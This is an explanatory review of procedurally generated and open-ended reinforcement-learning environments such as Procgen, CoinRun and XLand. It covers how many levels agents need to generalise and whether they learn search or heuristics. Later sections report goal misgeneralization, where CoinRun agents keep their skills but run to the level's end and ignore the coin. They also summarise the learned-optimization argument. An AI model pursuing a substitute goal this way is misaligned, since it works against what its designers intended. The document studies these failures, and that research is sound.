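# Procedurally generated and open-ended training environments, and how general the agents trained in them become

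## What procedurally generated training is and why variety was expected to matter

Procedural generation means creating levels, worlds or rules with an algorithm, from a random seed or a set of parameters, instead of by hand. Game designers use it to give players a new dungeon every time. Machine-learning researchers use it to train reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. Since about 2018, researchers have trained such agents on thousands to billions of generated levels and tasks, hoping that an agent that rarely meets the same situation twice will have to learn something general. It is still unclear how general these agents become, and whether they learn to look ahead and work out what to do or learn a large stock of responses that together cover most cases.

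### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning an agent and an environment take turns. At each time step the agent receives an observation (the pixels of a game screen, say) and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Most papers call one run of this, from the start until the agent wins, loses or runs out of time, an episode. The return is the total reward over the run, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1:

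$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. In modern work it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return.

An agent walking through a maze in first person sees only the corridor in front of it, whereas a view from above would show the whole state. This limited view is called partial observability. Two corridors can look alike but require opposite turns, so the agent's policy needs memory to act on past observations as well as the latest one.

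### A family of environments and a finite sample from it

For years the standard benchmarks tested agents in the same environment they had trained in. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) were concerned that agents in the best-known benchmark, a collection of Atari games, keep encountering nearly identical states, so a high score may reflect either skill or a memorised trajectory. They built Procgen, a suite of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, so that experimenters can hold some levels back for testing.

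Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the set-up a general form. A context *c* picks out one environment from a family. It stays fixed during an episode, and everything except the set of available actions may depend on it. In Procgen the context is a random seed. In other suites it is a list of parameters, such as the colours of objects and the angle of the camera. The experimenter trains on one set of contexts, $C_{train}$, and tests on another, $C_{test}$. Writing $R(\pi, C)$ for the average return of policy π over the contexts in *C*, the generalisation gap is

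$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{train}) - R(\pi, C_{test}).$$

The gap alone can mislead. An agent that averages 0.9 on its training levels and 0.6 on new ones has a gap of 0.3, while an agent that presses buttons at random might average 0.1 on both and have no gap. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the test return first. They also criticise seeds as convenient but opaque, because when an agent fails on a particular seed, the experimenter can't tell from the seed whether the layout, the colours or the enemies caused the failure. They recommend generators that also let the experimenter vary single factors on purpose.

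In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that the gap is more than ordinary overfitting, because reinforcement learning adds a difficulty of its own. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the otters unambiguously. Training favors map-reading, because the robot can learn the training zoos' maps perfectly. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would have done better to peek. Although the problem is formally fully observed, the otters' location is in effect hidden from an agent that has seen only a few maps.

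They also ran a small experiment in which an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It kept guessing until it was right and lost 1 point of reward for each wrong guess. On new pictures, a standard agent that guessed wrong repeated the same guess at every step. A variant that worked down its list of candidates performed equally well in training and better on new pictures. An agent that has memorized the training pictures no longer makes mistakes on them, so it doesn't learn what to do after one. With a training set too large to memorize, the agent should learn to recover from mistakes, because it would also make them during training and earn reward for recovering.

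### Levels, tasks and games

Papers in this field often report how many environments an agent trained on, but the number can mean different things. In Procgen it usually means the number of levels in one game. The generator changes the layout, artwork and enemy placement from level to level, while the rules and goal stay the same. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. The suite's 16 games provide a different kind of variety, but each agent trains on only one of them.

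XLand, DeepMind's generator of three-dimensional worlds, varies the tasks that agents train on. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world (terrain, objects and starting positions) combined with a goal for every player and the policies of the other players. Two tasks can share a world and reward opposite behaviour. In hide and seek, for example, one player earns reward while it can see its opponent and the other while it stays out of sight. An agent therefore has to take account of its goal as well as the terrain.

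The XLand paper uses "game" to mean a set of goals, one per player. The 700,000 games its agent trained on all have the same physics, controls and kinds of object, so they are not comparable to Procgen's sixteen games. Neither the number of levels nor the number of goals shows what happens when the rules themselves change, so neither is by itself a reason to expect competence in a game with different controls or dynamics.

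### What "open-ended" means

The term "open-ended" is used even more loosely. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found more than 200 machine-learning papers using the term in 2022 and very few attempts to define it. Some authors apply it to environments that supply endless problems, and others to agents that keep setting themselves new goals. Sigaud and colleagues say that an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something that the observer will consider new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct items. A finite task space therefore doesn't qualify, even if it contains billions of tasks, while a generator that asks an agent to count to ever larger numbers does. People who call a task space open-ended generally mean only that it is too large and varied for training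 to exhaust.

Stooke and colleagues call training open-ended when it keeps altering the tasks and objectives so that the agent never stops learning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a condition that one could in principle check: the process must be both novel and learnable to an observer. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after studying the first *t* items. The process is novel if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, some later item *T′* is harder to predict, so that $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. It is learnable if studying more of the history always lowers the expected error, so that $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*. Television static is learnable but soon stops being novel. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated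 channels is novel but not learnable, because its history doesn't help predict what comes next.

Hughes and colleagues apply the test to AdA, DeepMind's successor to the XLand agent, whose task space has 25 billion possible variants. They judge successive versions of the agent rather than its tasks. By this measure, AdA was open-ended for about a month of training before novelty began to level off. They attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and the limited size of the network. So a huge task space does not guarantee that training in it stays open-ended.

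### The argument that variety favours search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most explicit explanation of why variety should change what kind of thing a network learns, and not just how well it scores. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Producing good results doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in very effectively, but it doesn't search for anything, because its designer did the searching. Training a network is itself a search over weights, and they ask when that search will produce a network that runs a search of its own.

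Their toy model treats optimization as a budget, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose an environment has *N* instances and each needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that does *x* bits of search at run time, and the remainder goes on tuning responses in advance, spread over all *N* instances. Each instance then receives

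$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. The tuning term shrinks as *N* grows and the search term does not, because the network can direct its whole search at whichever instance it is facing.

An example with invented numbers shows the switch from tuning to search. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of run-time search takes ten bits of training, so $f(x) = 10x$. With 5 instances, pure tuning gives each one 200 bits and pure search gives it 100, so tuning is better. With 100 instances, tuning gives each one 10 bits and search still gives it 100, so search is better. The two are equal at ten instances.

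A second argument is that training tends to favour simple networks, and a search procedure can be a very compact way to store many answers. Suppose the way out of each maze passes 50 junctions, each with two ways onward. Listing the correct turns takes 50 bits per maze, or 50*N* bits for *N* mazes, plus whatever it takes to recognise which maze is which. Breadth-first search instead spreads outward from the start one square at a time, notes which neighbour led to each square, and follows the notes back once it reaches the exit. If that procedure takes 4,000 bits to write down, the list is shorter for fewer than 80 mazes, but for a million mazes the list needs 50 million bits and the procedure still needs 4,000. This comparison leaves out the time and working memory the procedure needs on every run. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even one maze could be enough to make the procedure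 the shorter option, if the maze's list of turns is long enough.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a controller in simulation, starting with a single environment and widening the ranges of friction, gravity, geometry and other properties whenever the controller did well enough. They hypothesised that a network of finite capacity could not memorise a separate solution for every environment in such a broad distribution, and that a network with memory would instead learn to adapt to whichever environment it was in.

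The argument from limited capacity is weaker than it sounds. Fifty million bits would fit, as raw storage, into fewer than two million ordinary 32-bit weights. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on an artificial task that required it to use new information in its input without changing its weights. The network switched from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks rose, but this was because of the relative speeds at which its memorising and generalising parts learned, not because it ran out of capacity.

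Several papers have found this switch in models of this kind. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reported that transformers trained on up to about 64 regression problems could not solve new ones, while those trained on more than roughly 2,900 learned much as they would have from an unlimited supply. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift in all its settings, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it still occurs when the training tasks have structure. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a further threshold, near 7,000 tasks in its set-up, above which a model would settle on the general solution without ever memorising the training tasks. These models predict sequences and do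 not act in an environment, so the thresholds do not carry over to agents. The experiments support the claim that training on many tasks pushes a network away from stored answers, but Hubinger and colleagues' argument also requires that the network learn to search, and a general solution need not involve any search.

### The rival possibility: reusable heuristics

If all of a maze's walls connect to the outer boundary, keeping one hand on the wall leads from the entrance to the exit. This rule is much shorter to write down than breadth-first search and doesn't compare routes. It wastes steps, which lowers return when rewards are discounted or time is short, but further rules can reduce the waste, such as skipping an opening that visibly ends in a wall or preferring the corridor that heads towards the exit. Two hundred such rules at 50 bits each take 10,000 bits. That is more than the 4,000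 for the search procedure, but it doesn't grow with the number of mazes either, and the difference is tiny compared with the 50 million bits for the list of answers. The storage argument therefore rules out the list of answers but does much less to distinguish search from a decent set of rules.

The budget model has the same weak point. It assumes that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, which is rarely true of levels from one generator. If a million levels need only a few hundred kinds of response, tuning one response improves performance on every level that uses it, and the effective *N* is a few hundred. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy and admit that *N* is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels of detail.

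They also list pressures that work against search. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, can be done perfectly with simple rules. When training uses far more computation than running the network, they expect training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of highly tuned heuristics. A penalty on running time also favours heuristics. Search may also be hard to reach through training, which improves a network in small steps, because a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps. It is easier to reach for a network that carries memory from step to step, since the network can spread a computation out and keep intermediate results.

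A model can learn heuristics instead of a short exact procedure, even when the supply of instances is practically endless. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examines how language models do arithmetic. It sorts individual neurons by the rule each one follows, such as favouring results within a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits, and its subtitle describes them together as a "bag of heuristics".

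Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The prediction may happen anywhere in the network, so the agent does not need a separate, explicit world model, meaning a component that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Planning in this sense is a search over courses of action. A heuristic is a learned response to a kind of situation that works without evaluating alternative futures, such as "turn right at a junction". A far subtler reaction to the shape of a whole board is also a heuristic if the network produces it without comparing futures.

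Many systems combine planning with learned heuristics. The strongest chess and Go programs run a hand-written tree search and use learned heuristics to choose which branches to explore. A trained agent might plan its route through a maze but steer round corners by reflex, or look two moves ahead and judge the resulting position by a rule of thumb. Scores alone don't show whether an agent is planning, because a good enough set of heuristics picks the same moves as a planner on every level tested. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied played better when given extra time to compute, which suggests planning, but the question stayed open until they examined its internal representations and found plans there.

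## Procgen: how many levels an agent needs before it generalises

How much variety an agent needs is easiest to measure in a game whose levels change while its rules stay the same. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the far left of a level seen from the side and has to get past pits, saws and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it, and only the coin earns reward. An attempt ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin. Each level is generated from one of about four billion seeds, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

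Each agent trained on one of nine sets of levels. Eight were finite, ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth supplied a new level every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so those with fewer levels replayed them more often. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Every experiment was run on both a small network with three convolutional layers, taken from earlier work on Atari games, and a deeper one known as IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin, averaged over five runs.

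| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

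When trained on 100 CoinRun levels, both networks solve nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. With 8,000 training levels, the deeper network's score on new levels is within a point of its training score, while the small network is still almost two points short with 16,000. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network.

The number of levels needed also depends heavily on the game. The same paper includes a maze game where the agent sees only the 9×9 patch of cells around it and has to remember where it has been. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap between training mazes and new ones was still about one percentage point at 64,000 mazes and disappeared at 128,000, roughly ten times as many levels as the deeper network needed in CoinRun.

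### Sixteen games with one interface

CoinRun became the first game in Procgen, the suite that Cobbe and colleagues published a year later. In all 16 games, the agent sees a 64×64 colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions, so researchers can run the same training program on every game. The generator varies the artwork and backgrounds in every game, and the table lists what else it varies.

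| Game | What the agent has to do | What the generator varies |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run right past obstacles to a coin | Platform sections, crates, obstacles |
| StarPilot | Dodge and shoot enemies in a scrolling shooter | Types of enemies and obstacles, and when they appear |
| CaveFlyer | Steer a ship through caves to a friendly ship | Cave layout; positions of enemies, targets and goal |
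| Dodgeball | Hit enemies with balls without touching the walls | Room layout; number and position of enemies |
| FruitBot | Steer through gaps, collecting only fruit | Barriers, gaps, gates and objects |
| Chaser | Collect orbs in a maze while enemies give chase | Maze layout, stars, starting points of enemies |
| Miner | Dig out diamonds without being crushed, then leave | Positions of boulders, diamonds and exit |
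| Jumper | Find a carrot, with a compass as guide | Layout of the world, obstacles |
| Leaper | Cross busy roads and a river of floating logs | Number of lanes; timing of cars and logs |
| Maze | Find the cheese | Maze layout, from 3×3 to 25×25 |
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones | When and where fish appear |
| Heist | Collect keys, open locks and reach a gem | Maze layout; positions of locks and keys |
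| Climber | Climb platforms and collect stars | Platforms, stars, flying monsters |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones | Which ships are enemies, when they appear, obstacles |
| Ninja | Jump between ledges to reach a mushroom | Ledges, bombs |
| BossFight | Dodge a boss's fire and shoot when its shields drop | The boss's health and attack sequence, rounds, meteors |

Most of this variation comes from rearranging familiar pieces. Plunder varies a little more, since the agent has to read from the screen which colour of ship to attack in each level.

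Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to depend on recognising objects and reacting to them, much as Atari games do. The standard versions need little or no memory, and networks with memory score about the same as those without it. A high Procgen score is therefore good evidence that an agent recognises what it sees in unfamiliar layouts, but weaker evidence that it plans, even in Maze and Heist, where planning would help.

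### The level-count experiment

For each game, Cobbe and colleagues built training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and trained a separate agent on each set with PPO for 200 million time steps. They then tested each agent on the game's full range of levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance, whereas a person who finishes a commercial platform game has seen a few dozen.

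In many of the games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the set grows, because more examples are harder to fit. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, produces its own examples by playing, and it can't learn from a reward it never reaches. Easy levels provide early rewards, and what the agent learns from them may help it get far enough in harder levels to earn rewards there too. Cobbe and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because nobody arranges the levels in order. It only works if the agent's skills transfer between levels, which is why it appears in large sets. Button presses memorised for an easy level don't help the agent on a hard one.

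The CoinRun paper also tested a harder variant with several coins scattered over larger levels. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 and the test score rose to 8.9. Both scores then rose together, to 13.8 at about 100,000 levels and roughly 16 with an unlimited supply. Agents trained on few levels get high training scores by memorising them, while agents trained on very many do so by learning skills that work across levels. The training score dips in between because the agent has too many levels to memorise and too few to learn the game well.

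These scores are consistent with the curriculum explanation but don't isolate it, because a larger set of levels has more variety of every kind as well as more easy levels. A second result supports the part of the explanation about reaching rewards. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on a single difficult level in each of eight games, chosen so that random play would almost never earn a reward. After 200 million steps, its average return was zero in all eight games, although PPO makes good progress in them when it trains on many levels.

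### Levels in a fixed order

Older benchmarks such as the Atari games present the same stages in the same order each time. To see how this affects learning, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels. Agents started on level one, moved to the next level when they succeeded, and went back to level one when they failed. The number of levels was unlimited, but agents rarely got past the twentieth in any game.

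In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves seemed to show steady progress. When the experimenters shuffled the levels, the scores collapsed, because the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Part of the reason must be that the fixed order had let them see so few levels, so the experiment is better evidence about this lack of variety than about fixed order itself. It does show that a rising training score on a game with fixed stages is no evidence of general skill, even when the stages look quite different.

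### The 500-level protocol

Training on seven or eight sets of levels in 16 games takes a lot of computing, since a single run takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor. As a standard test that needs less, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels per game and testing on new ones. They chose 500 because generalisation begins to appear at around that size, which leaves room for a better algorithm to show an improvement. Much of the later work uses an easier setting of every game, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps, intended for researchers with less computing power.

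Combining 16 games into one number requires a common scale, because a perfect score is 10 in CoinRun and 40 in BigFish. The normalised return is

$$R_{norm} = \frac{R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}},$$

where $R_{max}$ is roughly the best achievable score and $R_{min}$ is what an agent learns to score with its view of the screen blanked out. In CoinRun the coin is worth 10 and the blind agent averages about 5, so it reaches the coin in half of the levels without seeing anything. An agent that reaches it in 80% of levels averages 8 and gets a normalised return of 0.6. The two thirds of new levels that agents solved after training on 100 CoinRun levels therefore look less impressive than they did (though the CoinRun paper used an easier version of the game, which printed the agent's speed in a corner of the screen).

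In the 500-level test, PPO overfitted in most games. In some games, the gap between training and test scores was small only because the agent also did badly on its training levels.

### Larger networks generalise better

Larger networks generalised better than smaller ones, even though they have more room to memorise levels. Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the width of the IMPALA network's layers by two and by four, which multiplies the number of weights by about four and sixteen. The wider networks did better on new levels after training on 500, and they also learned faster when the supply of levels was unlimited. The small three-layer network from the Atari work almost completely failed to learn, even on its training levels.

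The CoinRun table has the same pattern. At 500 levels, the deeper network scores higher than the small one on its training levels and ten points higher on new ones. This counts against the idea that agents generalise because they run out of space to store answers, since the network with the most space generalised best in these experiments. The gains may not continue indefinitely, as the CoinRun paper found diminishing returns beyond a network somewhat larger than its deeper one.

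### The 2020 competition and later methods

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up and results of a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference that tested how much better algorithms could do with few levels. The organisers added four games that the entrants never saw: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Entrants submitted training code, and the organisers ran it from scratch on each of the 20 games. The hidden games therefore tested whether an algorithm worked on games its designers hadn't tuned it for, not whether an agent trained on one game could play another, which would be much harder.

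The code had 8 million time steps and two hours on one graphics processor per game. In one track it could train on unlimited levels and in the other on only 200. These are the normalised returns on new levels, averaged over all 20 games, for four of the finalists and the organisers' PPO baseline:

| Team | Unlimited levels | 200 levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.768 | 0.608 |
| MSRL | 0.670 | 0.529 |
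| Joao Schapke | 0.734 | 0.445 |
| three_thirds | 0.692 | 0.369 |
| Baseline | 0.370 | 0.200 |

Restricting the number of training levels hurt every entry, some more than others. Schapke's entry came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, though teams could enter different code in the two tracks, which may explain some of the drop. The CoinRun paper had warned that an algorithm that learns quickly from endless new levels is not necessarily the one that learns the most from a few.

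The winning team, TRI, used phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO that trains the policy and the estimate of future reward partly in separate phases. They also shifted the images at random and rescaled the rewards. MSRL came second with ordinary PPO, a penalty on large weights and a careful search over training settings. That alone raised the score from 0.20 to 0.53, so much of the algorithm's apparent limit was due to tuning.

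Later papers tried other ways to narrow the gap between training and test scores when agents train on only 200 levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that choosing which training levels to replay significantly narrowed the gap in 7 of the 16 games, and in 10 when combined with automatic alteration of the images. In *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues changed how the network represents its observations. They found that PPO keeps a small gap in FruitBot and StarPilot, but in BigFish and Dodgeball its score on new levels stalls while its training score keeps rising. In those two games the network's representation also became less tree-like during training. The situations that can follow from a given state branch like a tree, so they interpreted this as a sign that the network was picking up irrelevant details. Their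 method places the representation in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which trees fit with little distortion, and they report better scores on new levels in nearly all games. None of these methods eliminates the gap, and the papers used different training budgets, so their scores can't be ranked against each other.

### Why a finite set of levels leaves the agent uncertain

Ghosh and colleagues explain the gap through what a finite set of levels leaves open. Many different environments would be consistent with any 200 levels, and they disagree about what the agent should do in the 201st. Write *D* for the training levels and $P(M \mid D)$ for the probability, given those levels, that the true environment is *M*. The agent's situation in a new level is then the same as if someone had drawn an environment from this distribution and not told it which. If the initial probabilities were sensible,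 the expected return of a policy π on new levels is its average over the candidates:

$$J_{new}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

They call this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), in which the hidden part of the state is which environment the agent is in.

Suppose each level has two doors with an exit behind one of them, and a pattern on the wall shows which. After training, the agent reads the pattern correctly in all of its training levels and in 90% of new ones. It gets 20 tries, and each time it opens the wrong door it loses one point and returns to the same two doors.

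An agent that always opens the likelier of two doors loses nothing in the 90% of levels where that door is right. In the other 10%, it opens the wrong door 20 times and loses a point each time, so its average loss is 2 points per level. An agent that chooses at random on each try opens one wrong door per level on average, so it loses only 1 point. Ghosh and colleagues work out that an agent without memory does best if it chooses each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here √0.9 is three times √0.1, so the agent should pick the likelier door three times out of four, which reduces its average loss to about 0.6 points. An agent with memory can try the likelier door once and then switch to the other, for an average loss of 0.1 points.

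As with the clothing pictures, an agent that has memorised its training levels gets no practice recovering from mistakes, so it doesn't learn to switch doors. A training set too large to memorise provides that practice and also makes the agent's reading more reliable. When that reading is 99% reliable, an agent that never switches doors loses only 0.2 points.

The account fits some otherwise puzzling results. Cobbe and colleagues compared several ways to reduce overfitting in CoinRun agents trained on 500 levels. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any other method, including standard ones such as penalising large weights and randomly altering the images, although the agents in the randomness experiments trained for twice as long as most of the others. In the 2020 competition, a team named Gamma let its trained agent always take the action it rated highest.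 Mohanty and colleagues record that the agent got stuck in one place whenever a wrong action led back to the same state, as in the door problem. But when the agent sampled its actions freely, it died too often. The team settled on a smaller amount of randomness, and scores improved in every game.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that making an agent equally random everywhere can fail badly. On a path that forks ten times, with the exit at either the far left or the far right, the best agent without memory chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, so it succeeds in half of its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn one time in ten at each of the remaining nine forks, it succeeds in about 19%. An agent should act randomly only where it is unsure, but a general bonus rewards randomness everywhere.

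LEEP, a method meant to improve generalisation to new levels, trains four policies together. Each trains on a different random sample of the training levels and is penalised for straying from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. The combined policy therefore acts decisively in familiar situations, where the four agree, but may try several actions in unfamiliar ones, where they can disagree. With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about equally well in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than the untrained network's, and LEEP avoided this decline.

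Training four policies and averaging them, without the penalty, gave part of LEEP's improvement. The rest goes beyond the usual benefit of an ensemble, but the experiment doesn't show that it comes from better handling of uncertainty. The four policies also have no memory, so they can't learn the most valuable behaviour in the example, which is trying the other door.

### When the coin is always in the same place

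More levels can only reduce the agent's uncertainty about things that differ between levels. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the agent gets the same reward in every training level whether the reward is for collecting the coin or for reaching the end. Even a hundred thousand of these levels give it no evidence about which one is rewarded.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents learn to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 standard levels, ten times the most that Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the gap between training and test performance. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided monsters and crossed pits, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.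 Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Some agents pick up the moved coin simply because it lies in their path. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and their agent got the visible one only slightly more often. *CoinRun* (2023) later repeated the experiment. Its agent got the coin in 59% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the small difference could easily come from being better at staying alive. When this agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

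"Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to find out which the agents had learned. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and every time they went through and kept going right. PPO also trains a second part of the network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and it made no noticeable difference whether a coin was visible, so the critic had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had.

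Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training new agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. With just 2% of levels changed, the agents went for the coin far more often, even though ignoring every moved coin would have lost them reward in at most one training level in fifty. Changing more levels helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the original result, then trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level. That agent could find the coin anywhere in the level.

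So the number of levels in a training set is a poor guide to how the agent will behave when something that was constant in training changes. Two thousand levels with a moved coin corrected a failure that ninety-eight thousand standard levels had not. It is hard to know in advance which feature to vary. The coin's position is an obvious choice in hindsight, but Procgen's designers, who built the game specifically to test generalisation, did not vary it.

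Agents trained in a maze with the cheese always in the top right corner learned to head for the corner, and they kept doing so until training placed the cheese across a fairly large region. Features other than position can also mislead agents. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training had shown whether the reward depended on colour or shape.

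In a third test, based on Heist, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped them earn more reward. When the experimenters reversed the ratio and changed nothing else, the agents put off opening the last chests and went out of their way to collect keys they could never use.

Langosco and colleagues formally define an agent as goal-directed if its path through the environment is more probable for something pursuing some reward than for something following a fixed set of reactions. They applied this test only in a small grid world, on paths they had generated themselves. A path that heads straight for the wrong square counts as goal-directed, while one that wanders at random does not. The definition comes close to describing these agents as pursuing a goal of their own, but it covers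 only behaviour, and a network can meet it without comparing possible futures. Langosco and colleagues make no claim that their agents search internally, and learned heuristics can easily produce an agent that runs right while avoiding whatever is in the way.

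## XLand: generating goals as well as worlds

Unlike CoinRun, XLand changes the goal from task to task and gives the agent a description of it at every time step. Stooke and colleagues used XLand to try to train a single agent that would earn reward on its first attempt at an unfamiliar goal in an unfamiliar world.

### Worlds, goals and other players

Written as a formula, an XLand task for *n* players is

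$$x = \big(w,\ (g_1, \dots, g_n),\ (\pi_2, \dots, \pi_n)\big)$$

Here *w* is the world and $g_i$ is the goal of player *i*. Player 1 is the agent in training, and $\pi_2$ to $\pi_n$ are the policies of the other players. The other players do not learn during a task, so they are part of the agent's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

A program builds each world's terrain from tiles on a rectangular grid. It picks a square, chooses a tile at random, rules out neighbouring tiles that would not connect to it, and repeats until the grid is full. Ramps link floors at up to six heights. The program then places cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting point.

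Stooke and colleagues evolved hard-to-navigate worlds alongside a separate agent whose only goal was to reach a yellow object. The process began with an open room. At intervals it altered an existing world at random and kept the new version if the agent reached the object in at least one of 100 attempts but in fewer than half. As the agent improved, the surviving worlds developed long routes, forks and narrow paths. Worlds from this process became the basis for later training and testing.

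An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes at normal speed. The agent receives a small first-person image, some readings about any object it is holding, and its own goal. It does not see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has achieved its goal.

The same goal can require different behaviour depending on the other players. Suppose the agent and another player each earn reward for holding either the purple or the yellow sphere. If both spheres are in view, the agent should walk to the nearer one. If the other player gets to the purple sphere first, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the other player uses its tagging gadget on sight, the agent may need to hide or tag first.

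### Writing a goal and computing its reward

XLand builds goals from simple conditions that are either true or false at a given moment. Each condition uses one of four relations, which are near, on, see and hold. "Near" means within a metre, and "on" means touching a floor of a given colour. Applying these relations to objects, players and floors gives 212 conditions, and a goal can negate any of them.

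A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of conditions that must all hold at once. One example is "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow sphere, or be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it":

$$\begin{aligned} g = {} & \big[\text{hold}(\text{me, purple sphere}) \wedge \text{near}(\text{me, yellow sphere})\big] \\ & \vee \big[\text{near}(\text{me, yellow sphere}) \wedge \text{see}(\text{me, opponent}) \\ & \qquad \wedge \neg\,\text{hold}(\text{opponent, yellow sphere})\big] \end{aligned}$$

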